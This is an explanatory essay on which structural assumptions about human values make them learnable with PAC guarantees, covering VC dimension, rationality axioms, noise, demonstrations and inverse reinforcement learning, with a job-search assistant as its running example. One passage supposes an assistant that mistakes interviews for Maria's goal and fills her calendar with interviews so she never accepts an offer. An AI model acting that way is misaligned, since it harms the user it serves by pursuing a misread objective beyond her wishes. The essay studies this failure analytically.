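# Which structural assumptions about human values would make them learnable with guarantees

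## What it takes to learn someone's values with a guarantee

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment research that tries to infer what people value from evidence, such as their choices, answers or ratings, instead of relying on an engineer to write those values down. Written specifications tend to leave something out, and a capable system that optimises an incomplete one can do great harm to whatever it omits. Learning from evidence is also difficult, because any finite record of choices fits many different sets of values, which disagree about choices nobody has made yet. Some researchers therefore look for guarantees, which are theorems that bound how wrong the learned values can be after a stated number of observations. No such theorem holds for every conceivable kind of values, so each one depends on an assumption about what a person's values could be. The question is which assumptions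 are strong enough to prove a theorem and also true of people.

Suppose a job-search assistant uses yes-or-no questions to learn which trade-offs its user, Maria, accepts. Would she leave her present job for one that pays 200 euros more a month but adds an hour of commuting a day? What about 300 euros more and a worse boss? Her values can be modeled as a preference relation or a reward function. A preference relation records which of any two outcomes she ranks at least as high as the other, and each answer reveals one entry in it. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives every outcome a number, higher for what she values more. *Recovering utility* (2023) points out that learning a preference relation amounts to classification, because Maria's preference assigns each pair of options to one of two classes. The mathematics of classification therefore applies to values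 with little change.

The guarantee applies, at least, to whatever Maria's answers express. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists the claim that preferences adequately represent human values as one that current alignment practice assumes without argument. Maria may say yes to the long commute because the rent is due, and still believe that evenings with her children matter more than money. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not remove the difference between what she answers and what she values.

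### Probably approximately correct

The standard form of guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes it as follows. A fixed source, here the job market, produces questions at random, and the learner sees some of them with Maria's true answers. The learner also starts with a hypothesis class, the set of value systems it treats as possible. It must use the answers it has seen to produce a rule that predicts her answers to new questions. The PAC guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new questions from the same source. Sample complexity is the number of answers the guarantee requires for a given ε and δ.

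Both allowances are necessary. Without ε, the learner would have to be right even about a post on an oil rig, which may turn up once in ten thousand adverts, and it might have to see nearly every advert there is. Without δ, the guarantee would have to hold even when the sample happens to contain only night shifts, and no method can rule out that kind of bad luck.

The guarantee depends heavily on two conditions. New questions must come from the same source as the old ones, so answers about jobs in Lisbon give no guarantee about jobs in Greenland. The basic form of the guarantee also requires realizability, which means that Maria's true values must be in the hypothesis class. But the guarantee is distribution-free. It holds whatever that source is, so the learner doesn't need information about how common each kind of job is.

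### Why some restriction is unavoidable

If a designer avoids all assumptions by putting every possible pattern of answers into the hypothesis class, realizability holds automatically, but the guarantee is lost.

Suppose there are 2m possible questions, all equally likely, and a fair coin settles each of Maria's answers in advance. The assistant sees m answers, so at least half of the questions remain unseen. The answers it has seen carry no information about the others, so on an unseen question it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. Its average error is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼, whatever method it uses. Since this is an average over all patterns of answers, for any method there must be some pattern on which it does at least that badly.

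A method with an average error of ¼ can't be one that nearly always succeeds and very occasionally fails, because error never exceeds 1. If the chance of an error of ⅛ or more were below 1/7, the average would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × ⅛, which is exactly ¼. So for every method there is a pattern of values on which, with probability at least 1/7, it gets at least an eighth of the questions wrong. Harvey (2018) gives the proof in this form in *Machine Learning Theory*, and Hirata (2026) has verified the theorem by computer in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the problem when the supply of possible questions is endless, since for any number of answers m there are 2m questions on which to repeat the argument.

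The natural reply is that nobody's values are coin flips. Someone who accepts the extra hour for 200 euros will surely accept it for 300. That is quite right, but it is also a restriction on the hypothesis class, and the use of the theorem is to force such restrictions into the open. Researchers have proposed several: that choices obey axioms of rationality, that values come from a finite list, that they have a short description, that they are weighted sums of known features, that similar outcomes have similar value, or that an existing model already gets them nearly right. (The better-known impossibility result of Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann has a different root: even a complete record of behaviour does not separate a person's values from the person's mistakes.)

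### How much restriction is enough

If the extra commute is fixed at one hour and only the pay varies, we can assume that Maria has a threshold c, so that she accepts any rise of at least c euros and refuses any smaller one. This class is infinite, because c can take infinitely many values, but it is very easy to learn. The assistant can use the smallest rise she has accepted so far as its estimate of c. It can then err only on rises between c and that estimate. If at least one sampled offer falls in the stretch just above c that contains a fraction ε of all offers, the error is at most ε. The chance that m offers all miss that stretch is at most (1 − ε)^m, so with ε and δ both at 5%, 59 answers suffice.

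This class is easy to learn because it rules out some patterns of answers. If we ask Maria about rises of 150 and 250 euros, she may refuse both, accept both, or accept only the larger, but no threshold fits a yes to 150 and a no to 250. A class shatters a set of questions if every possible pattern of answers to them fits some member of the class. Thresholds shatter any single question but no pair. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that a class shatters, so thresholds have dimension 1. If Maria also turns down suspiciously generous offers, the rises she accepts form an interval with two unknown ends. Intervals shatter some pairs of questions but no set of three, since no interval includes the smallest and largest rises without the middle one, so their dimension is 2.

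The central theorem of the field is that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Wu (2019) states it in full in *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, and *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) states the same theorem for classes of preference relations. Finite dimension is necessary by the coin-flip argument, because a class of infinite dimension shatters some set of 2m questions for every m, which means it allows every pattern of answers on that set. Finite dimension is sufficient because, for large n, a class of dimension d fits at most about n^d of the 2^n patterns of answers to n questions, so a badly wrong rule becomes less likely to agree with all the answers by luck as n grows.

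The dimension also fixes the price. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) gives the best achievable rates, up to constant factors:

- (d + log(1/δ)) / ε answers if the person's values lie in the class;
- (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² answers if they need not.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) first showed that the realizable rate is attainable. If ε and δ are both 5% and constants are ignored, learning a class of dimension 50 takes about 1,060 answers with realizability and about 21,200 without it.

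The second rate removes the realizability assumption, but it requires twenty times the data and gives a weaker guarantee. Without realizability, the learner comes within ε of the best rule in the class, and that rule may be poor. If Maria judges jobs mainly by her colleagues and the class contains only rules about pay and distance, the learner will use 21,200 answers to find the least bad rule about pay and distance. A small class takes little data to learn but is likely to exclude the person's actual values, and every assumption about human values involves this tradeoff.

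### Predicting, recovering and acting

So far success has meant predicting Maria's answers. A designer may instead want to recover her reward function, which describes how much each thing matters to her. Or the designer may want the system to act with low regret. Regret is the value lost, measured by Maria's true values, when the system acts on the values it learned. Discussions of value learning often shift between these goals, but a guarantee for one may not hold for another.

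*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that an assistant can predict someone's choices without learning their values. Suppose Maria's reward is a weighted sum of good features, with unknown weights that are never negative, and every question asks her to choose between two jobs, one of which is better in all respects. She always picks the better job, so the assistant soon predicts her perfectly. But no number of these questions can reveal how she trades pay against time, because every set of weights yields the same answers. If the assistant can instead choose questions that offer real trade-offs, it can halve the range of possible weights with each answer, and the paper proves that the number of questions needed then grows only a little faster than the number of features.

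Even ideal questions don't fully determine a reward function. If Maria compares sure outcomes and never makes a mistake, changing her reward function doesn't change her choices as long as the order of outcomes stays the same. If she also chooses between gambles by their expected reward, the only changes that leave her choices the same are adding a constant to every reward and multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Suppose three jobs have rewards of either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, but if Maria is offered the middle job for certain or a coin flip between the best and the worst, which has an expected reward of 5, she should take the coin flip in the first case and the middle job in the second. An assistant that has learned only the order can't tell which option is better for her.

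When outcomes unfold over many steps, the reward function can also be changed by potential shaping, which assigns a number to every situation, adds it (discounted) to the reward on arrival and subtracts it on departure. Over any endless course of events, the additions and subtractions cancel except for the starting point's number, so the best plan stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue such changes for many kinds of data and use. They sensibly treat ambiguity in the learned reward as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. They apply this test to a fixed environment, and warn that ambiguity that is harmless there can become serious when the environment changes.

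### From rewards to noisy answers

Real people do slip, and hesitate, and answer the same question differently on Tuesday. The usual link between reward and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Developers of language models use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of responses and then trains the model to score highly on it.

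Noise of this kind adds information. If Maria never made mistakes, her choices would show only that she prefers A, but if she picks A 73% of the time, that frequency also shows by how much. Adding a constant to all rewards still changes nothing, because the formula contains only a difference, but doubling them now changes the predicted frequencies. Even the assistant whose questions were all one-sided can now learn about the weights, because they affect how often Maria mistakenly picks the worse job. All this information depends on the assumed shape of the noise, however, and Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not supply it. The amount of noise must also be assumed. If nobody knows how erratic Maria is, doubling the rewards and making her answers twice as erratic produces the same frequencies, so the scale again cannot be determined.

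The noise makes prediction harder. Ge and colleagues show that under Bradley–Terry, or any noise that varies smoothly around a tie, no learner can efficiently predict a person's true preferences for every source of questions. Their proof uses a source that offers only near-ties, so the answers are almost coin flips and the number needed grows exponentially in 1/ε. Efficient learning is possible again if the pairs are reasonably well spread out. The negative result matters less for anyone who cares about regret, since mistaking which of two nearly equal jobs Maria prefers leaves her almost as well off.

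Acting well can be possible even when prediction is not. Suppose the assistant can apply for any job either directly, which Maria always accepts, or through an agency, which she likes at some firms and dislikes at others without any pattern. Her possible opinions about agencies shatter every set of firms, so the VC dimension is infinite and her opinions cannot be predicted reliably. But an assistant that always applies directly never displeases her, and it needs no data. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) construct a class of this shape in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. They also show that the obvious method, fitting a reward function to the data and then maximising it, can fail on the same class, because the fitted function can match the data and still mark the agency as acceptable at every firm not yet seen.

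Learning someone's values can also be harder than predicting their choices. Maria says yes to interviews because interviews lead to jobs. A system that concludes from her answers that she likes interviews may predict her choices well for months, and then, given control of her calendar, fill it with interviews and never let her accept an offer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that something like this can happen in a small constructed example, where even a slight confusion of means with ends in the choice data makes a system that maximises the learned reward severely misaligned. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that a system that only imitates what Maria would have done can at best match human performance. To do better for Maria than she would do for herself, a system has to know what she ultimately wants.

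### Too little data or too much computation

Sample complexity measures how many answers a learner needs, but not how much computation it takes to find a rule that fits them. That computation can be prohibitive even when few answers are needed. Servedio gives the example of the yes-or-no functions that a logic circuit of moderate size can compute, a class that includes almost any practical rule. A number of examples polynomial in the size of the input is enough for a PAC guarantee, because any circuit in the class that fits them all is probably nearly right. However, no efficient algorithm appears able to find such a circuit.

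The same split between data and computation occurs when learning values themselves. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) studies how to learn, from pairwise comparisons, the rule by which a decision maker weighs the welfare of d people against one another. The VC dimension of this class of rules is below 8(d log₂ d + 1), which is less than 274 for ten people, so a moderate number of comparisons is enough. But the search for the best-fitting rule is non-convex, so a method that improves its guess step by step can get stuck at a poor one.

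Most results on computational hardness rest on conjectures about what algorithms can do, and a better algorithm or a faster machine may remove that obstacle. The coin-flip argument applies regardless of computing power. Even with unlimited time, a learner has no basis for predicting a person's answers to questions it has not seen, unless something is known about that person beforehand.

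## The assumption that choices obey rationality axioms

Economists usually start from two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Maria's preferences over jobs are complete if, for any two jobs, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks job A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. If her preferences satisfy both axioms, she could in principle rank all jobs from best to worst, with ties where she is indifferent.

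These axioms are attractive because they demand so little. They leave open what Maria values, so a miser and a saint can both satisfy them, and a designer can assume them without taking a view about what makes a life good. Completeness seems harmless because Maria will end up in some job whether or not she feels able to compare them. Violating transitivity could lose her money. If she preferred job A to B, B to C and C to A, she should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and after three payments she would be back in the job she started with. Much of economics builds on the same axioms. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) sets out the standard derivation of expected utility, which takes completeness and transitivity as its first axiom and ends with a utility function and a probability for every event. Experiments show that people sometimes violate the axioms, but we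 can suppose for now that Maria does not.

### What a ranking saves

Fifty jobs form 1,225 pairs. Assume Maria is never indifferent between two jobs. If her preferences need not be transitive, her choice from one pair has no bearing on her choice from any other, so the hypothesis class shatters all 1,225 pairs and the assistant can't predict her choice from any pair it hasn't asked about. If she ranks the jobs, the VC dimension falls from 1,225 to 49.

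We can see why by drawing each job as a dot and each question as a line between two dots. If some of the lines form a closed loop, say A–B, B–C and C–A, then no ranking fits the answers "A over B, B over C, C over A", so rankings do not shatter that set of questions. If there is no loop, some ranking fits every pattern of answers. Arrows drawn along the lines toward the preferred jobs can never lead back to where they began, so we can always list the jobs in an order that respects all the arrows. Rankings therefore shatter a set of pairs exactly when the pairs contain no loop. Fifty dots can have at most 49 lines without a loop, because each new line must join two separate clusters, and 50 clusters can merge only 49 times. The same argument gives n − 1 for n items. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, credits the result to the mathematician Gil Kalai, and *Semantic Sort*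 (2013) uses it to compare rankings with unrestricted answers.

This reduces the number of questions more when there are more jobs. With ε and δ both at 5% and constants ignored, a dimension of 49 requires about 1,040 random answers, which is hardly an improvement on asking about all 1,225 pairs. But the dimension grows linearly with the number of jobs, while the number of pairs grows quadratically. For 1,000 jobs, the assistant needs about 20,000 answers out of 499,500 possible, or 4%.

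The learner does much better if it can choose its questions. Ranking items by comparing them is a sorting problem, and merge sort, which ranks each half of the list and then merges the halves, fully ranks 50 jobs in at most 237 questions. No method can guarantee fewer than 215, because there are more than 2^214 possible orders and, in the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of those that remain. A teacher who already knew Maria's ranking could convey it with 49 examples, by comparing each job with the next one down.

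### Relaxing either axiom

The saving depends heavily on completeness, even though it looks like the more plausible of the two axioms. Maria may find some jobs incomparable, such as a dull job near her parents and an exciting one abroad. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems should allow for such preferences, and treats complete preferences as the special case in which one utility function, instead of several, governs a person's choices.

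Suppose we split the 50 jobs into two groups of 25, pair each job in the first group with each job in the second, and ask Maria whether she ranks the first job above the second. That makes 625 questions. If "no" can mean "I can't compare them", every pattern of answers is consistent, because transitivity links two answers only when the job that loses one comparison wins another, and the jobs in the second group never win. So the dimension is at least 625, and a short argument about triangles shows that it is no higher. Duan, Ouyang and Wang (2024), in *VC-dimensions Between Partially Ordered Sets and Totally Ordered Sets*, prove the same formula, n²/4 rounded down, for a related problem in which the learner tests incomplete orders against complete rankings instead of pairs. Without completeness, the dimension again grows with the square of the number of jobs, and transitivity alone only roughly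 halves it.

A modest violation of transitivity harms learnability less. Salant studies committees that choose between two options by majority, and points out that the results also apply to one person who uses several criteria. Suppose Maria judges jobs by pay, commute and colleagues, and picks whichever of two jobs wins on at least two criteria. Her choices can then form a cycle. If, from best to worst, she ranks the jobs A, B, C on pay, C, A, B on commute, and B, C, A on colleagues, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

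Salant proves that with three criteria and N options the dimension is at least 3(N − 2) and less than 3N log₂ N, which for 50 jobs means between 144 and 846. For very large N the bound 99N is tighter, so the growth is still linear. But even when Maria's choices happen to follow a perfect ranking, the assistant must now see her answers to all 1,225 pairs to be certain of them, because any unseen pair might be the exception. If it could learn the three rankings separately, 147 well-chosen examples would be enough. With many more criteria, majority choice can produce any pattern of answers, so assuming it no longer reduces the number of examples needed.

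### Why transitivity fails when outcomes are unlimited

Real jobs vary continuously in pay, hours and distance, so there are infinitely many possible jobs, not just 50. With infinitely many outcomes, the VC dimension of rankings is infinite. Suppose Maria compares any number of pairs in which no job appears twice, such as job 1 against job 2 and job 3 against job 4. However she answers, assigning a reward of 1 to every job she picks and 0 to every job she rejects gives a complete and transitive preference that fits all her answers. The class of rankings therefore shatters sets of pairs of any size, so there is no distribution-free guarantee.

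Transitivity can only connect comparisons that have an outcome in common. When the assistant draws questions at random from a world with many possible outcomes, almost none of them share one, so it can infer almost nothing further from Maria's answers, even if she is perfectly rational. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra reached a similar conclusion about consumers' demand at varying prices.

A weaker kind of learning is still possible. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove that an experimenter who keeps asking suitable questions indefinitely will come as close as desired to a person's true preference, even if it is not transitive. They assume that the preference is complete and continuous, so that a clear preference survives small changes in the options. They also assume local strictness, which means that if x is at least as good as y, then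 very close to them there are options x′ and y′ of which x′ is strictly better. Local strictness excludes broad regions of indifference, because a person who is indifferent to everything might give any answers. But the assistant can't know from convergence in the limit when to stop asking. For convergence rates that hold for the whole class of preferences at once, Chambers and colleagues also need the class to have a finite VC dimension.

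### Expected utility and its looser relatives

If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a theory of choice needs further axioms to have a finite VC dimension. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) work out what such axioms achieve for choice under uncertainty. They introduce the VC dimension with the example of a theorist who wants to publish an experiment that supports her theory. She cannot tamper with the subject's answers, but she does choose the questions, so a journal editor worries that the theory shatters them, meaning that every possible combination of answers would have fitted it. If the experiment has more questions than the theory's VC dimension, the theory cannot shatter them, so some answers would have refuted it. The number of answers a learner needs also depends on the VC dimension.

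In Basu and Echenique's setting, an option is a list of payoffs, one for each of n possible states of the world. Maria's start-up offer might pay well if the firm finds investors and badly if it doesn't. Under expected utility, she gives each state a probability, p₁ to pₙ, and prefers the option with the higher expected payoff. Payoffs are in units of utility, so the learner knows how good each one is and only has to infer the probabilities. If it also had to learn the utilities, all the dimensions below would be larger.

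The important addition is the independence axiom: if Maria ranks x at least as high as y, she also ranks a mixture of x and some z at least as high as the same mixture of y and z. Her answer therefore depends only on the difference x − y, a point in n-dimensional space, and if she says yes to several differences, she must say yes to any weighted average of them. The same holds for no. Johann Radon proved that any n + 2 points in n-dimensional space can be split into two groups such that some weighted average of the first group is also a weighted average of the second. If Maria said yes to the whole first group and no to the whole second, she would have to say both yes and no to that common point. So no set of n + 2 questions is shattered, and the dimension is at most n + 1. The limit falls to n if we also require continuity and that a payoff at least as high in every state is never worse.

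(Basu and Echenique put the dimension at exactly n. To show that it is no lower, they ask about n bets, each of which pays 1 in a single state, against a sure payoff of 1/n. But nobody can turn down all n bets, since n probabilities below 1/n cannot add up to 1. Leaving out one bet repairs the argument and gives n − 1. The growth is linear either way.)

Many sensible people don't maximise expected utility. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people dislike betting on unknown odds, so they would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, so no probabilities fit both.

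Two well-known economic models accommodate them. In Choquet expected utility, a person gives every event a weight. An event never weighs less than any event it contains, but the weights of separate events need not add up to the weight of their combination. In max–min expected utility, a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. The table gives Basu and Echenique's results, with the lower limit for expected utility corrected.

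| Model | VC dimension with n states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | n − 1 to n | at most 10 | at most 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | exponential in n, at most 2ⁿ + 1 | at least 252 | at least 184,756 |
| Max–min, three or more states | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The Choquet figures come from counting events. Ten states form 252 events of five states each, and none of these contains another, so the rule about larger events does not restrict their weights relative to one another. Suppose Maria is asked, for each event, whether she would take a bet that pays 1 if it happens over a sure payoff of ½. Whatever she answers, some set of weights fits. With 20 states, an editor would need more than 180,000 questions before he could trust the experiment, whereas 21 would be enough under expected utility. For learning with ε and δ at 5%, ignoring constants,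 the assistant needs about 460 answers under expected utility and at least 3.7 million under Choquet.

For max–min, the number of states determines whether the dimension is finite. With two states, Maria's choices depend only on the lowest and highest probabilities she entertains for the first state. The possible pairs of these numbers form a triangle, and each question cuts the triangle along a line. Three lines make at most seven regions, but shattering three questions would require eight, so the dimension is 2. With three states, her set of distributions can have any number of corners, and the dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique show this by placing any number of gambles along a curve, so that none is a mixture of the others. For every selection of these gambles, there is a set of distributions that would lead Maria to accept exactly that selection. Limiting the number of corners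 would make the dimension finite again, so the problem is the unrestricted set of distributions rather than pessimism itself.

### A single peak or a single rate of impatience

Sometimes the type of outcome makes a stronger restriction plausible. If jobs differ only in weekly hours, Maria probably has an ideal number, perhaps 30, and on each side of it prefers hours closer to it. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, considers them most plausible when the options are numbers, such as the size of a budget. Voters who care about both economic and social issues may well not have single-peaked preferences, and Conitzer knew of no study that measured how often voters do.

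With 50 options in a known order, Conitzer's method finds Maria's complete ranking in at most 54 questions, compared with 237 for an arbitrary ranking. The assistant first asks her to compare two neighbouring options in the middle of the range, which reveals which side her peak is on, and repeats this on that side until it finds the peak. After that, her next favourite is always one of the two options bordering the block already ranked, so the assistant needs at most one question to identify it.

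Yet single-peakedness does not give a PAC guarantee when hours vary continuously. Suppose Maria's peak is at 30 hours and she must choose between 29 and 31, 28 and 32, 27 and 33, and so on. She can prefer either option in each pair, regardless of her other answers, because one is always too short and the other too long. Finer steps give as many such pairs as we like, so the dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique give single-peaked preferences on a line as an example of finite dimension, but they assume that someone who prefers the smaller of two numbers must have a peak below it, when the peak could also lie between them. Their example does work if Maria ranks options only by their distance from her ideal. Each answer then shows which side of the midpoint her ideal is on, so her preferences follow the threshold rule, with dimension 1. For 50 options at known positions, 11 well-chosen questions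 are then enough to determine her whole ranking.

Choices over time allow a similar reduction. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* considers a person who compares plans that pay different amounts in each of T periods by adding up the payoffs, with smaller weights on later ones. If the weights can decline in any way, the dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1, or about 120 for employment contracts that run over 120 months. Under exponential discounting, a payoff in month t counts δᵗ times its face value, where δ is now a discount factor between 0 and 1, so one number fixes all the weights. The dimension is then at most 10. The difference in value between two contracts is a polynomial in δ with at most 119 roots other than zero. As δ rises from 0 to 1, Maria's answer to any one question therefore changes at most 119 times, and her answers to k questions can form at most 119k + 1 patterns. For 11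 questions, that is at most 1,310 patterns, fewer than the 2,048 that shattering requires. In general, the dimension grows like the logarithm of T, provided that the learner knows the formula for the weights. If the learner can also choose the questions, it can narrow down δ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

### Realism and the price of learning

Economists relaxed expected utility theory because it did not fit the choices of people like Ellsberg's bettors, but the looser models are far harder to learn. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2018), an earlier version of Basu and Echenique's work, describes the danger as overfitting, where a flexible model can match all of a person's past choices and still predict the next ones badly.

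But a more realistic model doesn't always need much more data to learn. Exponential discounting, for example, is well known to fit some behaviour badly. Many people would not wait from today until tomorrow for a slightly larger sum, but would happily wait from day 365 to day 366, and a constant rate of discounting cannot produce both choices. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a payoff after t periods the weight 1/(1 + αt), can. So can quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a second parameter that marks down everything except the present. According to *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, the VC dimension of both still grows only like the logarithm of T. Salant's three criteria likewise allow circular choices with a moderate increase in the data needed. These models each depart from the textbook in one specific way, whereas Choquet and max–min replace a short list of probabilities with a huge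 family of weights or sets. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) notes that the VC dimension was known for very few economic models, and proposes a different measure of how restrictive a theory is.

A designer who suspects that Maria dislikes unknown odds can still fit an expected-utility model. At the rate that applies without realizability, the designer would need about 9,200 answers to find nearly the best expected-utility model of her choices with 20 states, compared with millions for a Choquet model that might be true of her. If most of her decisions involve familiar odds, the simpler model may be good enough. But if the assistant mostly has to advise her on start-ups and untested careers, it will keep facing choices like those at Ellsberg's urn, where an expected-utility model gets at least one of her two strict preferences wrong whatever probabilities it assigns.

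## The assumption that only finitely many value systems are possible

Instead of relying on axioms, a designer can draw up a list of complete value systems, called candidates, and assume that Maria's is one of them. The list can be long. If six aspects of a job, such as pay, commute and colleagues, can each have one of ten levels of importance, there are already a million candidates. A candidate need not satisfy any axiom, as long as it implies a definite answer to every question.

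The simplest method is to ask Maria random questions and cross out every candidate that gets one wrong. A bad candidate, one that disagrees with her on at least 1% of questions, has at most a 99% chance of surviving each answer. Its chance of surviving 1,680 answers is at most 0.99^1680, or about one in 22 million. Even if all million candidates were bad, the chance that any survived would be at most a million times that, or just under 5%. Maria's true values always survive, so the assistant can pick any remaining candidate and be 95% sure that it is wrong on less than 1% of new questions.

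In general, the chance that some bad candidate on a list of N survives m answers is at most N(1 − ε)^m, which is less than Ne^(−εm). This falls below δ when

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Karlin's lecture notes *CSE 522* (2017) present this as the most basic bound on sample complexity. It agrees with VC theory, because shattering d questions takes 2^d different candidates, so a list of a million candidates has VC dimension at most 19.

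### Halving the list

An assistant that chooses its questions can do far better. If it can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates evenly, each answer removes half of them. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, 20 answers are enough to identify Maria's values exactly.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies the method of always asking the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. No method can guarantee success with fewer than log₂ N questions for N candidates, and this one can need far more if no question splits them evenly. Suppose there are a million jobs and a million candidates, and under each candidate Maria would accept exactly one job, a different one each time. Every "no" then removes a single candidate, and the search could take 999,999 questions. (Predicting her answers is still easy, since "no" is nearly always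 right.) Nowak proves that the method stays within a constant factor of log N under conditions that rule out such cases. One condition is that, for some mix of questions, every candidate implies "yes" about half the time.

Mistakes are a more practical problem. If Maria gets one answer in ten wrong, there is an 88% chance that at least one of her 20 answers is wrong and her true values are crossed out. The assistant could ask each question nine times and take the majority answer, which takes 180 questions and brings the chance of any wrong majority below 2%. Nowak's better method lowers the weight of candidates that conflict with an answer instead of removing them, and still needs only a constant multiple of log N questions. But both methods assume that her mistakes are independent. Maria will remember her earlier answers when a question is repeated, and if she is mistaken about what night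 shifts are like, she'll give the same wrong answer every time.

### Learning from examples of good answers

Sometimes the evidence is a set of good examples. Suppose the assistant has to learn to write application letters from ones Maria has sent. Many letters would be acceptable for each vacancy, but she shows it only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. It also arises in supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a language model on prompts paired with good responses.

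The designer could list Maria's possible policies, each of which specifies how often she sends each letter, or her possible reward functions, each of which specifies only which letters are acceptable. Joshi and colleagues argue that assuming a short list of reward functions is weaker than assuming a short list of policies, at least if every letter she sends is acceptable. Suppose ten letters are acceptable for each of 100 vacancies. Even if Maria always chooses evenly among some set of favourites, a single reward function is compatible with 1,023^100 policies, or about 10^301. Conversely, any list of policies can be turned into a list of reward functions of the same length or shorter, if we count a letter as acceptable whenever the policy sometimes produces it. An assistant that does well by that standard also does well by Maria's real one.

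The usual training method, likelihood maximisation, picks the policy that makes the observed letters most probable. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail even with only two candidates. Suppose that one candidate accepts only formal letters and the other accepts both formal and chatty ones. Maria's standard is the first, so she sends only formal letters, which fit both candidates however many she sends. A policy could copy her for every vacancy in the data and write chatty letters for all others. It would have the maximum likelihood but be wrong on every new vacancy.

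Considering only policies that choose evenly among acceptable letters doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 101 letters are acceptable under the true candidate, 100 are acceptable under a false one, and only one letter is acceptable under both. If Maria always sends that letter, its probability is 1/101 under the true candidate and 1/100 under the false one. Likelihood maximisation therefore chooses the false candidate, and the assistant writes an acceptable letter one time in 100.

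Joshi and colleagues' learner starts by giving every candidate a weight of 1. For each possible letter, it adds up the weights of the candidates under which that letter is acceptable, and it writes the letter with the highest total. It then receives Maria's letter, but no feedback on whether its own was acceptable. It removes every candidate under which her letter is unacceptable, then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate under which its own letter is unacceptable.

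The total weight never grows, because the learner's letter had at least as much weight behind it as Maria's, and so the learner removes at least as much weight as it adds. The true candidate is never removed, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total of N, so M is at most log₂ N. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many letters it writes. In the example with two candidates it makes none, because formal letters are acceptable under both.

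To get a guarantee for new vacancies, the learner goes through the examples once and then, for each new vacancy, uses its weights from a random point in that run. The number of examples needed is of order (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε, as with yes-or-no answers, and does not depend on how many letters are possible or acceptable. The guarantee is about acting well, and the assistant may never find out whether Maria would also have accepted a chatty letter.

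If Maria's own letters are sometimes poor, the assistant is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as she does, and the number of examples it needs rises to order 1/ε². Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that this increase is unavoidable if the assistant gives a single answer. Suppose there are two possible letters, only one is acceptable, and Maria picks it 52% of the time. To get within one percentage point of her record, the assistant must detect which letter she slightly favours, which takes on the order of 10,000 examples. If it may offer two drafts and only the better one counts, it can offer both letters and needs no examples. They also show that two drafts are enough to restore the 1/ε rate for every finite list, however bad the demonstrator.

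Finiteness matters more here than with yes-or-no answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes an infinite class that is impossible to learn from examples but trivial to learn from one direct question. Suppose Maria can choose between a safe letter and two bold ones for each vacancy. Under every candidate value system but one, the safe letter is always acceptable, along with one of the bold letters, which varies by vacancy without any pattern. Under the remaining one, both bold letters are always acceptable and the safe one never is. If Maria sends only bold letters, the assistant can't tell whether the safe letter is always or never acceptable, but it could find out by asking her once.

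### Watching one person in many tasks

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour that unfolds over time. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour in any single task, so Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider one person in a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as a bonus for finishing a project, and the person adds a private reward that stays the same across tasks. They prove that two private reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if the functions differ by a constant.

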